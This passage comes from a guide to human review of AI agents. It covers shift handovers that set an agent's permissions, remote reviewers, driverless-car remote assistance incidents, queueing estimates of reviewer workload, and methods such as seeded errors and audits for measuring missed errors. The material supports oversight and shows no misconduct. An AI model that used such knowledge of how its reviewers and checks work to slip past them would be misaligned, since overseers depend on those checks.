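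| Open doubt | In batch 19, 37 customers had two addresses and the agent kept the newer one. I suspect that some of the older ones were for invoices, but I haven't checked. I've asked Ruth Osei, who owns the change. |
| Permissions | The agent may write to the new system until 18:00. At 12:20 I also let it delete duplicates there. Withdraw that after batch 28. It may not delete anything in the old system. |
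| Checks to do | I have compared customers' balances in the two systems for batches 1 to 20. Compare the rest before the agent deletes any old records. |
| If something happens | If more than 20 records fail in a batch, stop the agent and ring Petr Novak. If it asks to delete old records early, refuse. |

Software can fill in the progress and permissions from the log, but Luis should write the open doubt himself. An agent's summary of its own work may leave out what worried him, and he may never have told the agent about it.

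Hanna first reads the note and the log on her own. She confirms that her screen has the same permissions and limits as Luis's, then asks him about anything unclear. Next she repeats the main points in her own words: the agent may delete duplicates in the new system until batch 28, and she will compare the balances from batch 21 onwards before it deletes any old records. Luis points out that she has left out the addresses, which Ruth also has to settle before the old records are deleted, and Hanna adds this to her list. She would probably have said yes if Luis had only asked whether she understood.

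At 13:14 Hanna says "I have the agent" and presses a button that transfers the right to approve its actions from Luis to her. Luis is responsible for anything that happens before that moment, including during the briefing, and Hanna for anything after it. She restarts the agent. Luis stays for ten more minutes to compare his note with the log, and finds that he let the agent skip 12 locked accounts in batch 8. Hanna adds them to the list of checks, because deleting the old records would have erased the only copy of their data.

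## Reviewers who work remotely

If Hanna worked in another city, Luis could still send her his note and call her, but he couldn't look over her shoulder at her screen, and she couldn't ask him a quick question across the desk. Distance can separate reviewers from each other or from the system they supervise. It can also mean that reviewers answer short requests from many systems and follow none closely. Each of these three situations causes different problems.

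### What distance takes away

Reviewers who work remotely don't overhear each other's doubts. In an office, a reviewer who mutters that a total looks odd may prompt a colleague to mention the same fault in another contract. At home, the same reviewer has to decide whether the doubt is worth a message, and will probably let many small doubts go. Remote reviewers also can't see whether a colleague is reading carefully or has left the desk.

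People who supervise a system remotely lose physical cues. A worker beside a machine may smell burning or hear a bearing grind, while a remote worker gets only what the sensors record and the software sends. Distance matters less when supervising an AI agent, because a reviewer would learn nothing useful from being in the server room. The nearest equivalent to the remote worker is a reviewer who can read the agent's summary but can't open the files it changed.

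A reviewer who answers requests from many systems has little time to understand any of them. The reviewer joins for a minute, answers one question and moves on, and may not know what the agent did just before or that a colleague refused the same request ten minutes earlier.

A team may have only one of these problems. Two programmers who watch the same agent all day from their homes work apart but know the case well. The staff who help driverless cars usually sit together in an operations centre but see each car only briefly.

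### Remote assistance for driverless cars

In early 2026, seven companies described their remote staff in letters to US senator Edward Markey. The vehicle usually initiates contact. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its staff respond when a truck sends a request, and give advice much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, software routes each request to someone trained for that type of question. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the person then returns to a shared pool to help the next car that sends a request. According to Waymo's letter, the car usually resolves the issue itself before anyone answers.

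Staff may answer a question about the scene, approve a plan the car proposes, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The companies say the car's software then decides whether the advice is safe to follow. Tesla gives its staff the most power. As a last resort, they can drive a car themselves, taking over at no more than 2 miles an hour and never going above 10. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 miles an hour, but says nobody has used it outside training.

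The line between advising and driving is less clear than the companies suggest. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, by Koopman, argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if the software stays in charge. Similarly, a reviewer who tells an AI agent whether a customer has left may in effect decide whether the agent deletes the customer's records.

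Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person, though fewer than that are on the road. Its 400,000 paid trips a week come to about 34 an hour for each person on duty. This figure doesn't measure how busy the staff are, because a trip may produce several requests or none. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

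Motional, another of the seven, reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The figure is now about 6%, because the cars have become better at getting around them. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. But they suggest that as a system improves, its reviewers get fewer routine questions and a larger share of strange ones, which may take longer to answer.

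Motional's staff can see through the car's outside cameras and sensors but can't see or hear inside the cabin, which protects passengers' privacy. Because the staff and the software rely on the same sensors, dirt on a camera can make both miss the same hazard. Their misses are then correlated even if the staff haven't seen the software's output.

Markey's office also worries about connection delays, which average between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that gave figures. Such delays could matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but they matter much less to someone answering a question about a stationary car, because reading the scene takes seconds and waiting for an available person can take much longer.

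### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

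Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, at least for answers to factual questions. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. In this case, the car had correctly stopped, but its software requested confirmation about the bus. It therefore had little basis for overruling the person's wrong answer, and it started moving again.

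The office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made little difference. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary account.

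The wording of the question may be part of the problem. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. A review team can avoid this by having its agents ask one thing at a time. The team can also require more evidence to let an agent resume than to stop it, for example by having the reviewer mark the relevant line in a contract or having a second person answer separately.

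Remote staff can also do things that a car can't. According to the NTSB, after another Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent requests faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited for an answer in the middle of traffic.

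Waymo's data shows 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each in the affected area, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

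The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. The Voice of San Francisco reported that city staff called it 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. A team that uses the same few people for routine requests and urgent calls can lose both services at once.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has addressed both, by setting up a system to rank problems by urgency and by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they hesitate less at dark junctions. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days. A company with five AI agents can likewise have each one ask before deleting a file, but it should recalculate its reviewers' workload before it runs fifty.

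Some of the stalled cars were blocking other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. AI agents can also block each other, for example when two agents each wait for a file the other has locked. A reviewer who sees one request at a time won't notice that the agents are blocking each other.

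The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The rules' emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A further law, which the governor signed on 30 September, will regulate where remote drivers work and how they are licensed. It will also require companies to have local technicians who can go to incidents, and to notify local governments when a whole system fails. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) gives July 2028 as the law's starting date.

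### How many agents one reviewer can serve

Suppose each AI agent asks for help twice an hour on average, and each request takes an average of two minutes. Twelve agents make 24 requests an hour, and a reviewer can handle 30, so the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. That sounds comfortable. But requests arrive at random, so several sometimes come together, and a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request. With λ requests an hour and a reviewer who can handle μ an hour,

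average wait = λ / [μ(μ − λ)] = 24 / (30 × 6) hours = 8 minutes.

Two more agents raise the load to 28 requests an hour. The reviewer's spare capacity, μ − λ, falls from six requests an hour to two, and the wait rises to 28 minutes.

| Staffing | Time each reviewer is busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 12 agents | 80% | 8 minutes | 76% |
| One reviewer, 14 agents | 93% | 28 minutes | 92% |
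| Two reviewers sharing 24 agents | 80% | 3.6 minutes | 64% |
| Two reviewers sharing 12 agents | 40% | 23 seconds | 17% |

Two reviewers who share 24 agents are each as busy as one reviewer with 12, but requests wait less than half as long. Sharing prevents one reviewer from being idle while requests pile up for the other, which can happen when each has a separate list. But a shared request may reach someone who hasn't followed the case and needs time to catch up.

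Even a little catching up cancels the gain. For two reviewers who share requests, the average wait is s·ρ²/(1 − ρ²), where s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of time each is busy. If catching up adds an average of 13 seconds to each request, the average wait returns to 8 minutes. If it adds 30 seconds, requests arrive as fast as the two reviewers can handle them, and the queue keeps growing. Reviewers can instead answer without catching up, which keeps the queue short but makes wrong answers more likely.

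The formulas assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that reviewers take them in order and never take a break. They also assume that handling times vary widely, with many short requests and a few long ones. If every request took exactly two minutes, requests from 12 agents would wait an average of 4 minutes for a single reviewer, instead of 8.

Another assumption is that an agent keeps working and sending new requests while an earlier one waits, but many agents stop. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, then works for an average of 30 minutes before asking again, the average wait is only 2.8 minutes with 12 agents and 3.9 with 14. The queue is shorter because stopped agents don't send new requests. With 14 agents, an average of 2.3 are stopped at any moment, so the shortage of reviewers still leaves work unfinished.

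The blackout showed that the most dangerous assumption is that requests arrive independently. If a shared database fails and all 12 agents ask for help at once, the last one waits about 22 minutes, even if the reviewer was free at the start. A team therefore needs a plan for surges as well as enough staff for an ordinary day. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more people, move work to another centre or offer fewer cars. For an AI team, the quickest of these options is to run fewer systems. Pausing two of the 14 agents cuts the expected wait from 28 minutes back to 8 once the backlog has cleared.

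### Remote intensive care

Hospitals have used remote monitoring for longer. Typically, doctors and nurses in a central room follow the vital signs, records and alarms of intensive-care patients in several hospitals. They can look at a patient through a camera and speak to the staff at the bedside, but can't examine the patient by hand.

Remote monitoring of intensive care has had mixed results. In a 2009 study in the medical journal JAMA, Eric Thomas and colleagues compared six American intensive care units before and after remote monitoring began. They found no clear overall improvement in survival or length of stay after allowing for how ill the patients were. Local doctors had given the remote team full authority to treat only about a third of the patients. For the rest, the team could intervene only in life-threatening emergencies.

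Limited authority may explain the weak result, but the study can't prove it because doctors chose which patients to entrust to the remote team. Still, a company should expect less from remote reviewers if they must ask a local manager before stopping an agent.

TELESCOPE was a randomised trial in 30 Brazilian intensive care units, with results published in 2024. In half of the units, a specialist joined the local team by video for daily rounds. Patients in those units didn't leave intensive care sooner than patients in the others. The specialists gave advice once a day instead of watching continuously, so the trial provides little evidence about remote monitoring of alarms. The results do suggest that adding a remote expert doesn't reliably help.

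Monitoring intensive care patients remotely is like supervising a long-running AI agent. In both, a case can deteriorate at any time and the remote person depends on what the screens show. But an AI agent may have nobody else watching it, whereas a patient also has nurses at the bedside who may notice trouble first.

### Separate checks and invisible effort

Distance can help two reviewers by keeping their checks separate, so that neither influences the other. In the simulated railway control room described earlier, pairs who checked separately were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Reviewers in different cities are already separated, but they can still influence each other through shared software. For example, one might write "this one looks fine" in a shared chat before the other has finished checking.

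Remote work does harm by preventing each reviewer from seeing how hard the other is working. Partners separated by partitions in the first Berlin experiment were in much the same position, and they checked less than people working alone.

Neither experiment tested the same pairs both in one room and in separate rooms, so neither measures the effect of distance. The Berlin pairs might have loafed just as much without partitions. Reviewers who sit together also can't reliably judge each other's effort, since a colleague who stares at the screen all morning may be taking in very little. Individual feedback, which worked in the later Berlin experiment, is probably a better remedy for loafing than seating reviewers together.

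Driverless-car companies already collect much of the data such feedback requires. Waymo logs every interaction and measures how often its staff are correct and how long they take. At Tesla, experienced staff audit a random selection of cases, and the company takes anyone with a gap in their knowledge off live work for coaching. Measuring speed is risky when the queue is long, because the easiest way for reviewers to improve their times is to answer before they understand the question. A team that records handling times should use them to plan staffing, and judge its reviewers on whether their answers were right.

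### Setting up a remote team

Remote reviewers need a shared log that they can understand in a few seconds. For each request, it should show what the agent is trying to do, its last few actions, any unresolved doubts, and earlier reviewers' answers. It should also group requests that arrive together. If six agents stop within a minute because they can't reach the same database, one person should find out why, instead of six reviewers each telling an agent to try again. For a blinded check, the log has to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer.

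Fixed assignment suits long tasks. Each agent has one named reviewer, who gets all its requests until the task ends or the reviewer properly hands it over. To avoid long queues, routine requests can go to any free colleague after, say, three minutes. Requests for irreversible actions wait for the named reviewer or a deputy who has read the log. Short, unrelated jobs can go into a common pool from the start, because little context is lost when the reviewer changes.

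When a question would take too long to answer while others wait, the reviewer can promise a callback. The agent stays stopped, the reviewer sets a time for the answer, and the software sends a reminder or passes the request to a deputy if the reviewer misses that time. This prevents rushed approvals and keeps difficult requests from being forgotten because two people each think the other is handling them. Emergency callers need a separate line with someone free to answer it.

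While an agent waits for a reviewer, it should be in a state that can safely last. Silence must never count as approval. With one reviewer for 12 agents, about one request in nine would wait more than 20 minutes under the assumptions above, so long delays would be normal. Stopping immediately can also be unsafe, as it was for the cars in San Francisco's junctions. An agent that moves customer accounts could finish or reverse the current batch before it stops. If it stopped halfway through, some customers might be missing from both the old system and the new one until a reviewer was free.

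## Measuring how many errors the team misses

A review team's software can record approvals, disagreements and reading time, but not the errors that nobody noticed. The team can estimate the share of errors it catches by planting errors, comparing what two reviewers found, or having someone re-examine accepted outputs.

### Approvals, agreement and time

In the worked case, one reviewer flags 82.5 of the 1,000 outputs and catches 35 of the 50 errors. A reviewer who flagged the same number at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about four errors. The approval rate does limit the share of errors a reviewer can catch, though. If 5% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer flags only 2%, that reviewer can catch at most 40% of the errors.

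In American courts, for example, if people sued over a debt don't respond, the court can grant a default judgment after checking the creditor's papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, re-examined 188 judgments from Los Angeles. They concluded that the court should have refused 4% and reduced the sum in 10%, and that 32% contained errors that needed correcting before judgment was granted. About half of the cases came from a sample of requests, and the court had eventually granted every request in that sample that reached review.

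Agreement between reviewers is no better as a measure, because two people who approve everything unread always agree. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two reviewers in the worked case miss errors independently, they agree on 88.9% of outputs. Each accepts 91.75% of outputs, so they would agree on 84.9% by chance, and kappa is only 0.27. Yet together they catch 91% of errors. If the second reviewer copied all of the first reviewer's verdicts, kappa would rise to 1, but the pair would catch only 70% of errors. Very high agreement on difficult work is therefore a reason to check for copying, while low agreement may mean that the rules are unclear.

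The law students who checked the Los Angeles cases agreed on at least 88% of verdicts for each of seven legal requirements. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 for five of the requirements. For the other two, the students passed every case, so their perfect agreement did not show whether they would recognise a failure.

Measuring review time can show that a workload is impossible. The court's attorneys had an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in about 55 pages. But longer reviews aren't always more accurate. In an experiment by Worledge and colleagues, law students with an AI assistant that cited the case files were 26% faster and 6% more accurate than students without it.

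Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI doesn't reveal the catch rate either, because overreliance is a behavior rather than an attitude, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known error that someone places among real outputs to test whether reviewers find it. One person outside the review team should prepare the seeded errors and keep a list of them.

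1. Choose the types. Start with errors that have escaped before and those the current model tends to make, and include omissions. Litvak drew up 62 categories of error in psychology papers before planting any, which helps prevent one familiar type from dominating.
2. Set the difficulty. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the AI systems found them too easily, and he had to make subtler ones. A team can try its errors on a few people who won't take the test, then drop those that everyone catches and those that experts can't agree are wrong.
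3. Make them look ordinary. Edit a real output, and keep its style, file name and date. Put some correct outputs through the same editing without adding an error. If reviewers flag these unusually often, something about the editing is giving the seeded errors away.
4. Keep them from taking effect. The software should hold each seeded output separately, so that approving it releases nothing. If the test involves an AI agent's action, the agent stays paused. Try out the block before using it on live work. A reviewer must then check the original output, because the seeded version took its place.
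5. Decide what counts as a catch. A comment that "some dates look odd" may not refer to the planted mistake. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, gave its judges descriptions of real defects mixed with six sham ones per document. Judges who match a reviewer's comment to a sham defect are giving credit too easily.
6. Score each reviewer and the team. Record who caught each error, whether it escaped everyone, and how many false alarms each person raised. As with the qualifying test, two people's results on the same errors also give their miss correlation.

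### How precise a score is

A reviewer who catches 32 of 40 seeded errors scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%. If another reviewer catches 28, the difference could easily be luck. A reviewer who catches 128 of 160 also scores 80%, but the interval narrows to 73% to 85%.

Large samples take time to collect. Suppose seven reviewers share the 1,000 outputs and the team plants ten errors a day. Each reviewer then needs about 28 working days to see 40 planted errors. The team's combined score becomes precise much sooner, so it is better for spotting a sudden change.

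A small sample can still reveal an extreme weakness. If a reviewer misses all eight seeded errors of one type, their catch rate for errors like those is probably below 37%. But these intervals account only for chance. If the seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones, the results will tend to overstate how many real errors the reviewer catches, and planting more seeded errors will make the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

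### Fictional weapons at airports

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the software shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the fake image removed.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. To find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, the study measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck.

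On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 images per person, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. The Spearman–Brown formula converts these figures to other sample sizes. Multiplying the number of images by k changes the reliability from r to

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With 40 images instead of 125, k is 0.32 and reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.43, so luck would account for more than half of the variation in scores. An AI review team might need fewer seeded errors if its members differ more in skill than these trained and certified screeners did.

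The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years. The average score had also risen, which left less room for differences between screeners. They may have improved, or come to recognise images they had seen before. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners with better scores on fictional threats were more likely to find these items, so the scores are useful for comparing people. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fictional ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of seeded errors may therefore catch less than 90% of real errors.

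One reason may be that some fictional threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it added the threat to a bag.

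Screeners might learn to look for fake-looking images instead of weapons. A review team would have the same problem if, for example, its seeded dates were in a different format from the AI's. Reviewers would catch them by noticing the format, so their scores would be a poor measure of whether they check dates.

### How seeding changes what reviewers do

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets, raise fewer false alarms and give up sooner when 2% of images contain a target than when half do. Seeding errors makes them more common, so it can change the catch rate the team is trying to measure.

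In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. When the researchers added extra images that usually contained one particular letter, students found 78.9% of that letter's appearances in the other images, up from 70.5%. The second letter seldom appeared in the extra images, and the rise in the share students found, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could be chance. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra images.

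If those results carry over to reading documents, planting only wrong totals would raise the team's score by making reviewers better at finding wrong totals, but they would be no better at noticing missing clauses.

Seeding may also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether seeded images could replace a second reader without adding work. Students looked for simulated tumours either in pairs or alone. Those working alone were given extra seeded images, which raised the share of images containing a tumour from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, the students with seeded images found more tumours, but their false alarms almost tripled because they had become more willing to report a tumour without getting better at recognising one.

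A review team would plant far fewer errors. Planting ten a day would raise the share of wrong outputs in the worked case from 5% to about 6%, which probably changes little. But if the AI made only ten errors a day, planting ten more would double the total. The measured catch rate might then apply only while seeding continued.

Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no fictional threat. A review team can avoid this by resolving each flag before revealing whether the error was seeded. The team should also show reviewers, the same day, which seeded errors they missed, since Becker and colleagues found that people who received feedback were more accurate.

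### Estimating missed errors from overlap

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then seeing how many of a second catch carry the mark. Researchers began applying the same method, called capture-recapture, to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The less the errors found by two reviewers overlap, the more errors probably remain.

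Suppose the first reviewer finds a errors, the second finds b, and m of these are the same. The method assumes that the first reviewer's catch rate is the same for all errors as for the ones the second reviewer found, which is m/b. The estimated total is therefore a divided by m/b, or

ab / m.

The estimated number of missed errors is the estimated total minus the errors that at least one reviewer found. The table applies this to 50 errors, first with the two reviewers from the worked case and then with the lawyer and the accountant from the earlier example.

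| Pair | Each finds | Both find | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 35 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Miss correlation of 0.4 | 35 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Lawyer and accountant | 30 | 13.5 | 20.2 | 3.5 |

The method fails when the miss correlation is 0.4 because the errors that the second reviewer finds are easier than average. The first reviewer finds 28.7 of the second reviewer's 35 errors, or 82%, but only 70% of all 50. The method therefore overestimates the first reviewer's detection rate and estimates a total of 42.7 errors instead of 50.

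In the earlier example, each reviewer finds 24.75 of the 25 easy errors, and both find 24.5. Of the 25 hard errors, each finds 10.25 and both find only 4.2. Applied to each group separately, the formula gives the correct total of 25. Combining the groups hides the small overlap on the hard errors, which makes the estimate too low. Sorting errors by difficulty would help, but a real team can't do this perfectly.

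The lawyer and the accountant have different specialities, so they seldom find the same errors, and the method greatly overestimates how many remain.

Capture-recapture tends to underestimate the number of errors in real inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, and they propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Two reviewers with similar skills should treat the estimate as a minimum and never use a low one as proof that few errors remain.

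The team must also remove false alarms before counting. Most false alarms come from only one reviewer, so if the team counted every flag in the worked case as an error, it would estimate a total of about 253 errors with independent reviewers. The second reviewer must not see the first reviewer's verdicts, because copying them all would make the estimated number of missed errors zero.

Seeded errors give a better estimate if they are as hard to find as real ones. A pair that catches 82.6% of seeded errors and finds 41.3 real ones has probably missed about 8.7.

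### Auditing accepted outputs later

In a delayed audit, someone re-examines a random sample of outputs that the team accepted weeks or months ago. By then, a missed deadline or a customer's complaint may have exposed an error that was hard to see at first. Unlike seeding, an audit finds errors the AI actually made.

The auditor needs more time than the original reviewer had. The law students who audited the Los Angeles judgments spent an average of 14 minutes on each case and followed detailed guidelines. Three students judged each case separately, and the majority decided. The audit should be blinded like any other second check, and it should include some flagged outputs.

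Audits take a lot of time when escapes are rare. In the worked case, only 1.6% of accepted outputs are wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about five escapes. Checking the sample at six minutes per output would take 30 hours. If the auditor found five escapes, the 95% interval for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong would run from about 0.7% to 3.8%, or 6.5 to 35 escapes a day. Since the reviewer catches 35 errors a day, the catch rate could be from 50% to 84%.

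The auditor may also overlook errors, especially if trained the same way as the reviewers. A small regular audit is still worth doing because it can reveal types of error that nobody thought to seed. The team can add these to its next set of seeded errors.

### Finding the cause

Each pattern in the table can have several causes, so a team should try one change at a time and measure again after each, preferably while some reviewers keep the old arrangement for comparison.

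| Pattern | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewers almost never disagree with the first | They can see the first verdict and rely on it | Hide the first verdict, then compare their catch rate on seeded errors |
| Reviewers catch less on shared outputs than on those they check alone | Social loafing | Give each person their own results, or split the outputs |
| Catches fall after shift changes, even after allowing for time worked | Open doubts get lost, or the new reviewer starts before understanding the case | Overlap the shifts, and have the new reviewer repeat the main points |
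| One error type always escapes | Nobody is responsible for it, or nobody knows how to recognise it | Name one person to check for it, and retrain the team on examples |
| Reviewers catch most seeded errors, but audits find many escapes | The seeded errors are too easy or recognisable | Model new ones on the escapes |
| Catches and false alarms rise together | Reviewers have become readier to flag anything | Plant fewer errors, and report false alarms beside catches |
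| Flags fall late in a session | Reviewers are tired, or more reluctant to flag | Offer a break, and check whether they miss more seeded errors |

### Scoring people without punishing them

Reviewers may reasonably object that secretly testing each person's work is surveillance. A manager could use the scores to cut pay or decide whom to dismiss. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results, and EU rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold. Penalties also give reviewers a reason to flag anything doubtful, or to warn one another about seeded errors.

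Chance can also make penalties unfair. If ten equally good reviewers each catch 80% of errors on average, and each sees 40 seeded errors, there is about a 36% chance that at least one will score below 70%.

Supporters of individual scoring can reply that feedback doesn't have to involve penalties. The Berlin experiment described earlier supports giving individual feedback, and Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said fictional threats made their work more engaging. But neither result comes from comparing feedback with and without penalties, and the Berlin participants had no job to lose.

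Some of the benefit of individual feedback may come from being watched. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which people found more targets when researchers filmed them. A team therefore can't honestly claim that individual feedback involves no monitoring, but it can limit who sees the scores and what they are used for.

Individual feedback is worth trying on those terms. The team should tell reviewers in advance that errors will be planted, but not which outputs will contain them. Each reviewer sees their own results, a trainer sees everyone's, and managers see only the team's totals. The scores don't affect pay. After a low score, the trainer first checks the reviewer's workload and how difficult the errors were, then offers practice and a longer test.

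A reviewer who keeps missing dangerous errors after that can't go on approving such outputs alone, even if nobody is to blame. The team should agree before the longer test what result would mean moving a reviewer to different work, so that nobody learns the rule only after failing.
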